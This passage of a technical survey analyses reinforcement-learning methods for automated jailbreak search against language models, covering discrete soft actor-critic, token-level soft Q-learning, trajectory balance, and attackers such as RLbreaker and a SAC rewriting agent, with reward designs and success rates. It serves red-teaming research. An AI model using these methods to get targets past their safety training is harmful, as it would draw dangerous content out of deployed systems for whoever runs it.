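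Discrete entropy is never negative, so even a deterministic policy exceeds a target entropy of H̄ = −1 by 1, and every update lowers α. Implementations commonly adjust log α, which keeps α positive. With the Adam optimiser and the learning rate of 0.0003 that Christodoulou used, log α would fall by roughly 0.0003 per update, leaving α at about 5% of its starting value after 10,000 updates. As the entropy term fades, training becomes ordinary reinforcement learning, with no warning to the person running it.

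Christodoulou's entropy target of 98% of the maximum avoids that problem but makes the policy almost uniform. With five actions, the best one can have a probability of at most about 0.31 if the other four are equally likely. If the best action succeeds 80% of the time and the others 30%, the attacker succeeds 45% of the time, compared with 40% for picking at random.

The constraint applies to the average over states, so the policy can be more deterministic in some states if it is more random in others. This helps little, because even if the policy chose uniformly in half of all states, the probability of the best action in the other half could reach only about 0.35.

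| Desired entropy, as a share of the maximum | Nats (five actions) | Highest probability for one action, others equal |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 1.58 | 0.31 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.998 |

In the worked example, α would keep rising until it reached about 0.55, when operation 2 would have a probability of 30%. The entropy bonus would then be about 0.87 per rewrite, nearly as large as the reward of 1 for a successful attack.

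### Explanations for the poor results

Christodoulou tested discrete SAC on 20 Atari games, with 100,000 steps of play in each and five random seeds. He compared it with Rainbow, which combines several improvements to Q-learning and has no separate actor. Discrete SAC scored higher in 10 games, and he called it roughly competitive, noting that he had not tuned it while Rainbow had been tuned a good deal. However, his results also show that discrete SAC scored lower than a random player in seven games.

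Xu and colleagues blame the constant target entropy, arguing that in most environments no good policy is as random as the 98% setting requires. A low setting causes a different failure. α drops early, while the critic's estimates are still poor, and the policy settles on one action per state. Once a softmax policy is nearly deterministic, it changes slowly. Continuous SAC suffers less from this because a Gaussian policy can shift its mean without widening its spread.

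A low target entropy can also be unreachable. In Ms. Pac-Man, which has nine actions, 1% of the maximum entropy is 0.022 nats, but the policy's entropy levelled off at about 0.1 nats, presumably because some actions have almost the same effect. Because the entropy stayed above its target, α fell exponentially. The same could easily happen with rewriting operations, since two of them may work equally well against a given attack target.

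TES-SAC starts with the maximum entropy as its target and lowers the target by a fixed factor whenever the policy's entropy has settled near it. In tests across 24 environments against constant settings of 0.98, 0.5 and 0.01, TES-SAC beat all three in eight environments, more than any one constant did. It had no clear win in the other 16, and each environment had only three runs, so the results support the criticism of constant targets more than they support this particular schedule.

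*Revisiting Discrete Soft Actor-Critic* (Zhou, Lin and colleagues, 2022) attributes the trouble to two other causes. In the game Asterix, the policy's entropy fell quickly early in training, the critics' targets shifted with it, and the score stopped improving even after entropy recovered. Taking the smaller of two critics' estimates also made the values too low, which discourages the learner from trying actions that may be good. In tests on Frostbite and Ms. Pac-Man, a single critic overestimated values but still scored much better.

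Their remedy penalises the actor for changing its entropy too fast, averages the two delayed critics instead of taking the smaller value, and clips large changes to the critics. After 10 million steps on 20 games, the modified version's mean score was 220% of a human player's, against 151% for discrete SAC, and its median was 114% against 91%, with random play counted as 0%. It did better in 14 games and worse in five, including Frostbite, which they had used to illustrate the diagnosis and where it scored 646 against the baseline's 4,806.

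Zhou and colleagues also report a much larger advantage after one million steps, a mean of 38.5% against 0.5%. However, the scores they list for discrete SAC at one million steps are the ones Christodoulou published for 100,000 steps, so the two methods are not compared after the same amount of training.

In *Dissecting Discrete Soft Actor-Critic*, Asad, Babanezhad and Vaswani (2025) propose a simpler cause. SAC includes entropy in both the actor's loss and the critics' targets. They removed it from the critics but kept it in the actor, and still adjusted α automatically. On 20 Atari games with five seeds each, the modified version greatly improved on the default. It scored 0.92, compared with 0.78 for DQN, a standard Q-learning method, and 0.68 for PPO. These scores are interquartile means, which average the middle half of all runs, on a scale where random play is 0 and a human player is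 1.

They then used this variant to check the earlier explanations. Taking the smaller of the two critics' estimates no longer did any harm, and the variant beat the methods of both Zhou and colleagues and Xu and colleagues while keeping a constant desired entropy. The earlier findings came from learners whose critics included entropy, so this result doesn't refute them, but it suggests that the problems they describe are serious mainly when the critics include entropy.

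In the same experiments, discrete SAC with a fixed α tuned for each game could perform well with or without entropy in the critics, which suggests that the automatic adjustment of α is the problem. A plausible reason is that a steady entropy bonus shifts the Q-values by a steady amount, whereas a changing α keeps moving them. With five actions, γ = 0.99 and a policy near the 98% setting, raising α by 0.01 eventually raises the Q-values by about 1.6 in a long game. Christodoulou clipped rewards to between −1 and 1, so this increase exceeds the largest possible reward for a single step.

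Removing entropy from the critics reduces the full maximum-entropy objective to only an entropy bonus in the policy loss. Asad and colleagues prove that, in the exact tabular setting, the error remaining after long training is at most proportional to α. The change also does not remove the cap on the best action's probability if the target entropy stays at 98% of the maximum.

When entropy was removed from the actor as well, discrete SAC scored no better than random play. A related method of theirs, which limits how far each update can move the policy, reached 1.12 without any entropy term once it made ten actor updates at a time. Entropy is therefore not the only way to stop a discrete policy from collapsing during training.

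### What Atari can and cannot show

The strongest Atari result under the name of discrete SAC comes from *Generalizing soft actor-critic algorithms to discrete action spaces* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which added an actor to BBF ("bigger, better, faster"), a descendant of Rainbow designed to learn from little play. On 26 games limited to 100,000 steps each, the combined method, SAC-BBF, raised the interquartile mean score from BBF's 1.045 to 1.088. It also trained in less than a third of the time, because it made two updates per step instead of eight. BBF reached only 0.94 with two updates per step, but with eight it still did better than SAC-BBF on a measure of how far an agent falls short of human scores.

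However, SAC-BBF is weak evidence for maximum-entropy learning. Its critics contain no entropy term, and its actor's entropy bonus has a weight of only 0.01, which declines to zero during training. On five games, letting the bonus fade gave an interquartile mean of 0.75, while keeping it constant gave at most 0.58. The result supports using an off-policy actor with a temporary exploration bonus.

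Zhang and colleagues attribute much of their success to one line of code, which subtracts the policy's average Q-value from the Q-value of each sampled action. Their actor learns from these samples, and the subtraction reduces noise. Without it, the interquartile mean on another five games fell from 2.49 to about zero. They suggest that earlier discrete versions failed because they lacked this step. This can't explain the failure of Christodoulou's algorithm, because it sums over all actions exactly, and subtracting the same number from every Q-value leaves the gradient of that sum unchanged.

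Atari games are a reasonable test of whether an algorithm can learn stably from a replay buffer with a short list of actions, but their episodes can be much longer than those in attack search. A game can last thousands of steps, which gives entropy bonuses time to accumulate in the Q-values. Far less accumulates when an attacker stops after ten rewrites. When every episode is a single attempt, there is no next state, so the critic learns only the reward, and removing entropy from its targets changes nothing. Asad and colleagues' diagnosis may therefore matter little for short attacks.

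Data is also harder to collect in attack search than in Atari. In Atari research, 100,000 steps is a small amount of data, about two hours of play. An attacker that sends one query per rewrite would need 100,000 queries to take as many steps. Christodoulou's learner acted at random for its first 20,000 steps, which would exhaust many query budgets before learning began.

Atari scores also don't reward variety. Gradually removing the entropy bonus improved them, but it might harm a search for many different failures. Atari results don't show how SAC handles judges that make mistakes or targets that answer the same prompt differently on each call. Ikramullah and colleagues applied SAC directly to attack search, and results of that kind are better evidence here than any game score.

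### Mixed discrete and continuous actions

Some attackers would need to make both kinds of choice at once, such as picking a rewriting operation d and a sampling temperature c for the helper model that carries it out. The policy can choose the operation first and the number second, with probability π(d | s) π(c | s, d). The learner can then sum over operations exactly and use reparameterised samples for the numbers:

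The soft state value is V(s) = Σ_d π(d | s) [Q(s, d, c_d) − α₁ log π(d | s) − α₂ log π(c_d | s, d)], where c_d = μ_d + σ_d ε.

Separate entropy coefficients for the operation and the number are safer than a single shared one. Suppose the desired entropy is 0.8 nats for the operation and −1 for the number (here a temperature), and the learner enforces only the total, −0.2. A policy that always picks the same operation has a discrete entropy of zero, but it can still meet the total by varying the temperature more widely, so meeting the total doesn't guarantee that the attacker uses more than one operation.

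An alternative is to make discrete choices behave like continuous ones. Fan and Wang (2021), in *Soft Actor-Critic With Integer Actions*, use the straight-through Gumbel-softmax, which picks one option when the network computes its output but substitutes a smooth approximation when it computes gradients. They turn the chosen option into an integer and pass it to an ordinary SAC critic. For a robot with six joints and 17 settings per joint, listing every combination takes about 24 million outputs and listing each joint's settings separately takes 102, whereas Fan and Wang need six numbers, one per joint. Their integer version performed about as well as continuous SAC on simulated robots and outperformed PPO at controlling simulated power networks.

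The method relies on the actions being ordered, because the critic treats setting 3 as lying between 2 and 4. It suits an attacker choosing how many examples to include in a prompt, but not one choosing among rewriting operations or tokens, whose numbering is arbitrary.

### One output per token

The discrete critic needs a lot of memory when the actions are the tokens of a language model. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a last hidden layer of 4,096 units, a network's output layer alone has about 410 million weights. The actor needs such a layer anyway, but two critics and their delayed copies add four more, with about 1.6 billion weights in total. For a batch of 64 prompts with forty tokens each, every network produces 256 million outputs, which take up about one gigabyte at four bytes each.

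Modern hardware can handle that, but the scarcity of data is harder to overcome. Each stored step provides a target for only one of the critic's outputs. Ten thousand prompts of forty tokens contain 400,000 steps. That is an average of 80,000 steps per action if the actions are five rewriting operations, but only four if they are the tokens in the vocabulary. Those four would come from different contexts, and many tokens would never appear, yet the exact sum includes the critic's estimates for all of them. Asad and colleagues found that their variant also improved on the default in games with substantially larger action lists than Atari's, but a list of game-controller inputs is far smaller than a vocabulary.

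The usual target entropy, 98% of the maximum, also fails here. The maximum for 100,000 tokens is 11.5 nats. At 98% of that, the most likely token can have a probability of only about 3% if the others are equally likely, so the text would be almost random. The cap of 0.5 nats that Yin and colleagues suggest for their attacker is about 4% of the maximum.

A critic can avoid the wide output layer by taking the token as an input, as continuous SAC does with its action. But it must then run once for every token it evaluates, so the learner has to sample a few tokens, which brings back the noise that the exact sums removed. Guo and colleagues' soft Q-learning for text needs no separate critics because it treats the language model's own token scores as Q-values.

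## Writing adversarial text one token at a time

An attacker can write its own prompts instead of choosing among a few rewriting operations, in which case each token is an action. Guo and colleagues write that reinforcement learning is difficult in this setting because the attacker has tens of thousands of tokens to choose from at every step and is rewarded only after the last one.

A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴ possible prompts of twenty tokens, and nearly all of them are gibberish that gets no reward, so an attacker model with random initial weights will almost never find a successful prompt to learn from. Guo and colleagues trained two models on a standard text-generation benchmark, one from random weights with a policy gradient and the other by imitating example texts. The policy-gradient model scored 0 on BLEU, which measures overlap with reference texts on a scale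 from 0 to 100, and the imitation model scored about 42. Researchers who use policy gradients for text therefore usually start from a model that already writes fluently.

The late reward also slows the critic's learning. In ordinary Q-learning, the learning target for one token is mostly the critic's own estimate for the next. If only the twentieth token brings a reward, the estimate for that token has to improve before the estimate for the nineteenth can, and so on back to the first.

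### Token scores as soft Q-values

A language model applies the softmax to its token scores, called logits, just as the best maximum-entropy policy applies it to Q(s, a)/α. Guo and colleagues set α to 1 and treat each logit f(a | s) as a soft Q-value. The soft value of an unfinished text is then V(s) = log Σ exp f(a | s), summed over the vocabulary. The model can compute this value from its existing logits, so one network serves as both policy and critic. Nachum, Norouzi and colleagues (2017) had already proposed such a shared network for reinforcement learning in general in *Bridging the Gap Between Value and Policy Based Reinforcement Learning*.

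This works less well when the attacker starts from a pretrained language model. Adding 10 to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged but raises V by 10. Ordinary language-model training depends only on the probabilities, so it doesn't tie the overall level of the logits to expected rewards. This may be partly why Guo and colleagues found pretrained models harder to fine-tune with their method. They suspect a mismatch between the two training objectives. *ShiQ* (2025) also reports that a naive Q-learning update on a language model's logits is ineffective, and derives corrected losses.

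### Path consistency

The softmax policy can also be written as π(a | s) = exp((Q(s, a) − V(s))/α). Taking logarithms and replacing Q(s, a) with r(s, a) + γV(s′), where s′ is the text with the new token added, gives

V(s) − γV(s′) = r(s, a) − α log π(a | s).

Nachum and colleagues base a method called path consistency learning on this equation. They prove that the best policy and its soft values satisfy it for every state and action, and that any policy and values that do so are optimal. A learner can therefore measure how far the two sides differ and train to close the gap. With α = 1, Guo and colleagues' one-step loss is

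½ [r + γV̄(s′) − V̄(s) − log π(a | s)]²,

where the bars mark values from a delayed copy of the model.

The one-step loss still passes the reward back one token at a time. To avoid this, the learner can write out the equation for every remaining token and add the results. Each intermediate value then appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and cancels. Without discounting, this leaves

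V(sₜ) = r − α Σ log π(aₗ | sₗ), with the sum running from token t to the last token,

where r is the final reward. The multi-step loss, again with α = 1, is

½ [r − V̄(sₜ) − Σ log π(aₗ | sₗ)]².

The final reward now enters the loss at every position in the prompt. Guo and colleagues train on both losses together, which did better than the one-step loss alone in a test on generating sentences that follow from a given sentence.

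Both losses change the score of every token in the vocabulary, because log π(a | s) depends on all of them. Ordinary Q-learning would change only the score of the token that the attacker wrote. If that token had probability 0.2 and its probability should rise, the gradient raises its score with a weight of 0.8 and lowers the other scores with a combined weight of 0.8, divided according to the tokens' probabilities. The attempt still provides evidence only about the token the attacker wrote, so it doesn't show which of the others is best.

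The losses also work on text from any source, because the consistency equation holds for every sequence of tokens, including bad ones. Ordinary Q-learning has no sound multi-step equivalent, as Nachum and colleagues point out. It defines a state's value by assuming that the best action comes next, so that value can't be estimated from the rewards that follow a poor action. In the soft version, the term −α log π(a | s) makes up the difference between the state's value and the value of the action taken.

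Nachum and colleagues warn that their squared loss is biased when the next state is random. A token-level attacker largely avoids this bias because adding a token to a text always gives the same new text. The target's random responses affect only the reward, and this noise adds a constant to the expected loss without moving its minimum. The bias can return in a conversation, where the target's random reply becomes part of the next state.

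### A two-token example

Suppose the vocabulary has two tokens, a and b, and every prompt is two tokens long. With α = 1 and no discounting, the best policy gives each string a probability proportional to the exponential of its reward.

| String | Reward | exp(reward) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| aa | 2 | 7.39 | 0.610 |
| ab | 0 | 1.00 | 0.083 |
| ba | 1 | 2.72 | 0.225 |
| bb | 0 | 1.00 | 0.083 |

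The attacker has to produce these probabilities one token at a time, so it needs the soft value of each unfinished string. After an initial *a*, the possible rewards are 2 and 0, and the soft value is log(e² + e⁰) = 2.127. After an initial *b*, it is log(e¹ + e⁰) = 1.313. For the empty string, it is log(e^2.127 + e^1.313) = 2.494. The best policy therefore writes *a* first with probability exp(2.127 − 2.494) = 0.693 and then a second *a* with probability exp(2 − 2.127) = 0.881. It produces *aa* with probability 0.693 × 0.881 = 0.610, as in the table.

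The consistency equation holds at each step of the path to aa. At the first token, the value falls by 2.494 − 2.127 = 0.367, which equals −log 0.693. At the second, the value of 2.127 equals the reward of 2 minus log 0.881. Over the whole string, 2.494 = 2 − log 0.610.

The learner can use the same equation to learn from failures. If an untrained attacker gives each string a probability of 0.25, then −log 0.25 = 1.386 for every string. If the starting value of 2.494 is already known, the sum for aa is 2 + 1.386 = 3.386, which is above 2.494, so training raises the probability of aa. The sum for bb is 0 + 1.386 = 1.386, which is below 2.494, so training lowers the probability of bb. In practice, the learner has to estimate the starting value at the same time, and an error in that estimate can move a string's probability in the wrong direction.

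### An early attack on a text classifier

Guo and colleagues tested their method on an entailment classifier, which takes two sentences and predicts whether the second follows from the first. They trained a small generator to write second sentences that the classifier would label as following from any first sentence. The reward combined the output of the classifier under attack with a fluency score from GPT-2 and a penalty for repetition. The generator started from random weights and learned from its own attempts and from the second sentences in MultiNLI, a public dataset of sentence pairs.

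The baseline was a generator that first imitated the same dataset and then trained with a policy gradient. Guo and colleagues varied how freely each generator sampled its tokens, and soft Q-learning did better at every level of diversity. The baseline had collapsed onto a few sentences, and freer sampling did not restore the variety. Of the two sample attacks they give, one from each generator, the classifier accepted the soft Q-learning attack for 97.4% of the first sentences in the test set and the baseline's for 90.5%.

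These two percentages describe single sentences, so they do not measure how often either generator succeeds. The soft Q-learning generator had also found and exploited one unusual place name that the classifier responded to, so some of its measured variety may have been different wording around one weakness. The experiment also did not include PPO or specialised attack methods, which Guo and colleagues considered unsuitable for readable attacks that work on any input.

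In *RLPrompt*, Deng, Wang and colleagues (2022) used only the on-policy part of this method to find prompts that improve a frozen model's performance on ordinary tasks. Many of the prompts they found were gibberish.

### Trajectory balance

Trajectory balance starts from the distribution that the attacker should produce. Suppose each finished prompt x has a positive score R(x), and the attacker should write x with probability R(x)/Z, where Z is the sum of the scores of all possible prompts. If p(x) is the attacker's current probability of writing x, the product of its token probabilities, then the desired result is

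log p(x) + log Z − log R(x) = 0.

Nobody can add up the scores of 10⁹⁴ prompts, so the learner treats log Z as one more adjustable number. It trains this number together with the attacker's weights to minimise

[log p(x) + log Z − log R(x)]².

*Trajectory balance* (Malkin et al., 2022) proves that if this loss is zero for every possible x, the attacker samples prompts in exact proportion to their scores. The paper introduced the loss for generative flow networks (GFlowNets), which build objects such as molecules piece by piece. The word "flow" refers to a comparison with water running through branching pipes, where each finished object receives an amount equal to its score. In the two-token example, with R(x) = exp(r(x)), 12.11 units enter at the start, with 8.39 flowing towards *a* and 3.72 towards *b*. The attacker therefore chooses *a* as its first token 69% of the time.

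For text, this is path consistency applied to the whole prompt. Set R(x) = exp(r(x)/α) and multiply the trajectory-balance error by α:

α log p(x) + α log Z − r(x).

This is the multi-step path consistency error with its sign reversed, and α log Z is the soft value of the empty prompt. In the example, that value is log 12.11, or 2.494. The squared losses therefore differ by a factor of α², apart from a constant factor. *Discrete Probabilistic Inference as Control in Multi-path Environments* (2024) proves a more general version for objects that an agent can build in several ways. A plain entropy objective would make an object with six routes six times as likely as an equally good object with one, so the reward needs an extra term to correct for this. Text written from left to right doesn't need the correction because each prompt has only one route.

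Trajectory balance offers little new when it trains only on prompts that the current attacker has just written. Whitammer and colleagues prove that training on such samples amounts to minimising a KL divergence, as does maximising reward plus the entropy of whole prompts. In this case, the estimate of log Z does not change the average update, although it can reduce noise. The advantage of trajectory balance is that it can also train on other text, including text that other machines collect while the learner updates.

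With stored text, the estimate of log Z matters more. If it is too high, training lowers the probability even of prompts that the attacker already writes at the right rate. Every token in a prompt also receives the same error, whether or not it contributed to the result. *Rooted Absorbed Prefix Trajectory Balance with Submodular Replay for GFlowNet Training* (2026) explains how this can reduce variety. A few high-scoring sequences dominate the updates, and many of them share the same opening. Training keeps reinforcing that opening and covers the alternatives too little.

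### The remaining parts of soft actor-critic

Both token-level methods keep two parts of soft actor-critic, the entropy objective and the use of stored attempts. Neither keeps the separate twin critics.

| Part of discrete SAC | Soft Q-learning for text | Trajectory balance |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy in the objective | kept | kept, over whole prompts |
| Learning from stored attempts | kept | kept |
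| Two critics | the model's own token scores | one learned number, log Z |
| Delayed critics | a delayed copy of the model | none |
| Automatic adjustment of α | none | none |

SAC's twin critics limit overestimates, which could otherwise spread from one step to earlier ones. Trajectory balance compares the attacker's probabilities with the judge's actual score, so errors can't spread through a chain of estimates. However, the attacker has no critic to estimate whether a half-written prompt is promising. Results with trajectory balance therefore support using entropy and replay in attack search, but they cannot show whether SAC's critics would help.

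### A two-stage attacker

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Learning diverse attacks on large language models for robust red-teaming*, trained attackers with trajectory balance against five language models, from GPT-2 to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using only black-box access. The attacker was a 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2. They first fine-tuned it on 3,003 harmful requests from public datasets so that it would write plausible attacks before reinforcement learning began.

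For each new prompt, Lee and colleagues collected five responses from the target, and a classifier gave each one a probability of being toxic. At their usual settings, the score of a prompt was

R(x) = q(x)¹⁰ ρ(x),

where q(x) is the geometric mean of the five probabilities and ρ(x) is the probability of the prompt under the frozen starting model. The tenth power strongly favours the best attacks. If two prompts are equally likely under the starting model, one with q = 0.9 should appear 357 times as often as one with q = 0.5.

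The geometric mean also favours reliable attacks. Suppose the classifier gives 0.9 to half of the responses to a prompt and 0.01 to the rest. The ordinary average is 0.455, but the geometric mean is 0.095. A prompt that always scores 0.455 would appear over six million times as often as this one. An attacker trained this way will mostly ignore weaknesses that show up on only some calls.

The learner draws about half of each batch from a replay buffer and the rest from the current attacker. It often changes the sampling temperature for new prompts, so some are more random than the attacker's usual output. The buffer stores each prompt with its score, so a prompt that got a lucky set of responses keeps its inflated score. Over 5,000 updates with 128 prompts each, the attacker writes roughly 320,000 new prompts, which require about 1.6 million queries.

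Lee and colleagues found this first stage hard to tune. When they varied the exponent on the classifier's score, the attacker either produced prompts that were similar to one another or lost much of its success rate, so they added a second stage. They collected every prompt from the first stage whose toxicity score and fluency passed fixed thresholds, reset the attacker to its starting weights, and trained it to imitate the collection. All prompts above the thresholds counted equally, however high their scores. Against Llama-2-7b-chat, the second stage took about two hours, compared with nearly 42 for the first, and needed no new queries.

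They compared the result with fine-tuning alone, in-context learning with five example attacks given to GPT-2, and two on-policy learners. The latter were REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient method, and PPO with an entropy bonus and Hong and colleagues' novelty reward. The table gives the percentage of 1,024 prompts that drew a toxic response, averaged over five runs. Every trained attacker learned against Gemma-2b alone.

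| Attacker | Gemma-2b (trained on) | Llama-2-7b | Llama-3-70b | Gemma-7b | Mistral-7b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-context learning | 18.3 | 8.1 | 20.3 | 24.9 | 25.5 |
| Fine-tuning alone | 3.9 | 0.2 | 2.1 | 1.2 | 6.3 |
| REINFORCE | 98.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 90.8 |
| PPO with novelty | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Trajectory balance | 11.6 | 5.2 | 13.2 | 14.7 | 43.6 |
| Trajectory balance, both stages | 85.2 | 27.4 | 52.0 | 67.8 | 66.6 |

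REINFORCE had the highest success rate on Gemma-2b, but it wrote almost the same prompt every time, and that prompt failed on nine of the ten other models that Lee and colleagues tried. The two-stage attacker's prompts transferred to all ten, at rates from 23% on Llama-2-70b to 77% on a later version of Gemma-2b. They also trained an attacker against Llama-2-7b. It succeeded 62.7% of the time, and about 65% of its prompts also worked on GPT-4o. This suggests many were requests that several models would answer, rather than exploits of a flaw in Llama-2.

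The stored prompts are also useful against new targets. Lee and colleagues rescored the prompts from the Gemma-2b run with each of five other models and repeated only the second stage. This improved on direct transfer without another long training run. They also fine-tuned a separate copy of Gemma-2b to refuse each method's prompts. The copy trained on the two-stage attacker's prompts was the most robust to the other reinforcement-learning attackers, and none of the other copies withstood the two-stage attacker.

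The success rates depend heavily on the judge. When Lee and colleagues used an older hate-speech classifier to judge attacks on Llama-2-7b, the attacker learned to write hateful requests that the model refused. In their examples, that classifier scored the exchanges between 0.72 and 0.96, while Llama-Guard, a safety classifier built on a language model, scored them at 0.02 or less. They therefore used Llama-Guard for all the safety-trained targets.

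### Sources of the improvement

In the table, the first stage (trajectory balance alone) did worse than in-context learning on Gemma-2b and on nine of the ten other models. Its main contribution was the successful prompts it found, which the second stage used to train a good attacker. But in-context learning also succeeded 18% of the time, so Lee and colleagues could have trained an attacker to imitate its successes instead. Their comparison does not include this simpler method, so it cannot show how much of the improvement required trajectory balance.

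When PPO was used to collect prompts against Llama-2-7b, it found none that passed the thresholds, while trajectory balance found 9,021. However, PPO may have been badly tuned. On Gemma-2b, it started from a fine-tuned model that succeeded 3.9% of the time, and training reduced that to zero. Its prompts against Llama-2-7b were very varied, with an average cosine distance of 0.85 between their embeddings, compared with 0.68 for the two-stage attacker. This suggests that the novelty reward had outweighed the reward for success.

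Kwon and colleagues got a different result with Qwen2.5-1.5B as both attacker and target. Plain PPO succeeded 91.7% of the time and PPO with the novelty reward 36.8%, but each method's successes fell into only three or four groups of similar prompts. Lee and colleagues' trajectory-balance code succeeded 93.8% of the time, with about 18 groups among 1,024 prompts. Kwon and colleagues mention a replay buffer for this baseline but no second stage.

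Average distance can hide this kind of repetition. An attacker that used only eighteen prompts, all equally often and each at a distance of 0.72 from the others, would have an average distance of 0.68, the same as Lee and colleagues' two-stage attacker.

Kwon and colleagues blame much of the collapse on the difficulty of estimating Z. Their alternative compares two prompts at a time:

[log(p(x₁)/p(x₂)) − log(R(x₁)/R(x₂))]².

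Z appears in both prompts' errors, so subtracting one error from the other cancels it. In the two-token example, aa should be e times as likely as ba, whatever Z is. The full method also skips pairs with nearly equal scores, because the difference could be noise, and uses the fluency filter in place of the reference model's probability. It found 134 groups with a success rate of 92.6%.

Their own tests suggest that Z was the smaller problem. These are the numbers of groups that each loss found under different rewards:

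| Reward | Trajectory balance | Pairwise loss |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity score alone | 0 | 0 |
| Toxicity score × reference probability | 14 | 20 |
| Toxicity score with fluency filter | 67 | 108 |

Replacing the reference probability with the filter multiplied the number of groups by about five with either loss. Removing Z multiplied it by about one and a half. With the toxicity score alone, the attacker ended up producing gibberish and found no successful attacks with either loss.

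In *Generating Attacks for LLMs with GFlowNets*, Ozcam, Onen and colleagues (2026) repeated the two-stage recipe with newer models, training Qwen3-1.7B to attack Gemma3-4B. The success rate rose from 8% after fine-tuning alone to 79% after both stages, and the prompts became somewhat less similar to one another. They did not report results for the first stage separately, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from trajectory balance and how much from imitating the prompts it had found.

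## Choosing among ways to rewrite a prompt

A token-level attacker has to learn both how to write and what to try. An attacker that chooses from a short list of rewriting operations, such as shortening or rephrasing a prompt, doesn't have to learn how to write, because a separate language model does the rewriting. Ikramullah and colleagues' attacker works this way, and is apparently the only published one trained with soft actor-critic.

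### A short list of operations

*When LLM Meets DRL* (Chen, Nie and colleagues, 2024) describes RLbreaker, an influential early version. Each attack starts with a harmful question inside a template, the surrounding text meant to get the target to answer. A frozen text encoder turns the prompt into a list of numbers, and a small network uses them to choose among five operations: rephrasing the template, shortening it, expanding it, writing a similar one, or combining it with another. A helper model carries out the operation, and the target responds to the new prompt. The reward is the similarity between the response and a reference answer. The attacker rewrites the prompt up to five times per episode and learns with PPO.

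The network can be small because it doesn't generate text. Mohammedalamen and colleagues, who built on RLbreaker, give their PPO policy two hidden layers of 64 units. With a prompt encoding of about a thousand numbers, such a policy has roughly 70,000 weights, compared with 124 million in the GPT-2 attacker that Lee and colleagues trained. The policy in *Jailbreaking Large Language Models through Iterative Tool-Disguised Attacks via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) takes a state of only 15 numbers. A list of five operations also suits discrete SAC, which can compute expectations over all five exactly.

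Chen et al. tested whether the learned choice matters by replacing their policy with random selection and with a language model that picked the operation. Success fell markedly in both cases, so the policy added something beyond the templates and the helper. They also tried an attacker that appended tokens to the question one at a time, and it never succeeded. Token-level attackers can work, however, if they start from models that already write fluently, as those of Perez et al. and Lee et al. did.

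Chen and colleagues' theoretical argument for learning is weaker. They compare two ways of finding one square on a grid of n² squares. Visiting every square in order takes at most n² visits, while picking squares at random takes about 3n² visits for a 95% chance of success. But the orderly search uses no feedback and is faster only because it never visits a square twice, so the example doesn't show whether learning from rewards helps.

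A system can also separate the choice of strategy from its wording without reinforcement learning. *SRTJ* (2026) builds up reusable rules from past attempts and trains no policy, whereas *RL-JACK* (Chen, Nie and colleagues, 2024) trains a policy to choose among strategies taken from earlier attacks.

### Limits set by the helper model

If h(x′ | s, a) is the probability that the helper writes prompt x′ when asked to apply operation a in state s, the attacker produces x′ with probability

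p(x′ | s) = Σₐ π(a | s) h(x′ | s, a).

The policy controls only the weights π(a | s), so it can't produce a prompt that the helper never writes, or make the helper's best output more likely than the best operation allows. Suppose one operation yields a working prompt 10% of the time and the other operations never do. The best policy then succeeds on only 10% of single rewrites, whereas a token-level attacker could learn to write the working prompt every time. RLbreaker partly overcomes this limit by saving templates found in training and using them as starting points for new questions.

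The helper's randomness also adds noise to the reward. A low score may mean that the operation was a poor choice, that the helper carried it out badly, or that the target happened to refuse. The critic averages over all three, so it needs more attempts to tell similar operations apart.

The helper may also refuse to rewrite a harmful request. Suppose an operation succeeds 80% of the time when the helper performs it, but the helper refuses half the time. Its Q-value is then 0.4, and the policy will prefer an operation that succeeds 50% of the time without refusals. Because of the helper's safety training, the attacker has learned to avoid a serious weakness in the target. Mohammedalamen and colleagues prevent this by using helpers without safety training. They found three such helpers largely interchangeable, except that a Qwen helper did better against a Qwen target.

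A longer list of operations widens the search but gives the policy more to learn. Choosing three times from five operations allows 125 sequences, while choosing three times from ten allows 1,000. When Mohammedalamen and colleagues added five operations known from earlier attacks, PPO did worse against every target, even though the original operations were still available. They suggest that the attacker had too little data to learn which operations worked. Longer episodes raised success against the two Llama models, lowered it against Qwen, and made little difference against Tiny-aya.

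### The soft actor-critic attacker

Ikramullah and colleagues use a SAC policy that picks one of five operations (translation, encoding, role-play, splitting a request into parts, or using euphemisms). It also sets the prompt's length, the helper's sampling temperature and the strength of any persona, each as a continuous value from 0 to 1. Its state contains the category of harmful request, the dialogue so far, the current operation and the current settings. The policy can therefore adapt to the target's replies, unlike RLbreaker, whose state contains only the current prompt.

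The helper, Yi-9B, writes the prompt, and a judge based on LLaMA-3-Instruct rates the result for success, stealth, novelty, efficiency and impact. The reward at turn t is

Rₜ = Σᵢ wᵢ(t) rᵢ − λ_q C_q − λ_d C_d − λ_ℓ C_ℓ,

where rᵢ is a rescaled rating and wᵢ(t) is its weight. The three costs penalise calls to the target, near-copies of earlier prompts, and prompts over a length limit. The total is clipped to between −1 and 1. Early in training, the weights favour novelty and stealth; later they shift towards success and impact. Ikramullah and colleagues don't report the values of these weights or of the λ coefficients.

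An episode lasts at most three turns. It ends sooner if the rescaled success rating reaches 0.5, or if the average of the success and stealth ratings over two turns falls below 0.2. Yi-9B has had safety training, so it sometimes refuses to write the prompt. A refusal ends the episode with a low reward and without calling the target. Ikramullah and colleagues leave the effect of these refusals on the policy to future work and don't say how common they are.

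Ikramullah and colleagues draw each replay batch of 256 attempts equally from five reward groups. If the highest-reward group makes up 1% of the buffer, an average batch includes about 51 of its attempts, compared with two or three under ordinary sampling. They then reweight the samples to correct for the uneven sampling. With a full correction, each of those 51 attempts has 0.05 times the weight it would have under ordinary sampling, so successes appear more regularly in training but the average update stays the same.

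Ikramullah and colleagues started training from requests in SORRY-Bench, a dataset for testing refusals, and tested the attacker on harmful requests from another dataset, JailbreakBench. In the table of their results, the calls per test item are the success rate multiplied by the queries per success, and the last column gives the share of two-word sequences that are distinct.

| Target | Success rate | Queries per success | Calls per test item | Distinct two-word sequences |
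|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.955 | 2.38 | 2.27 | 0.698 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 0.943 | 2.41 | 2.27 | 0.675 |
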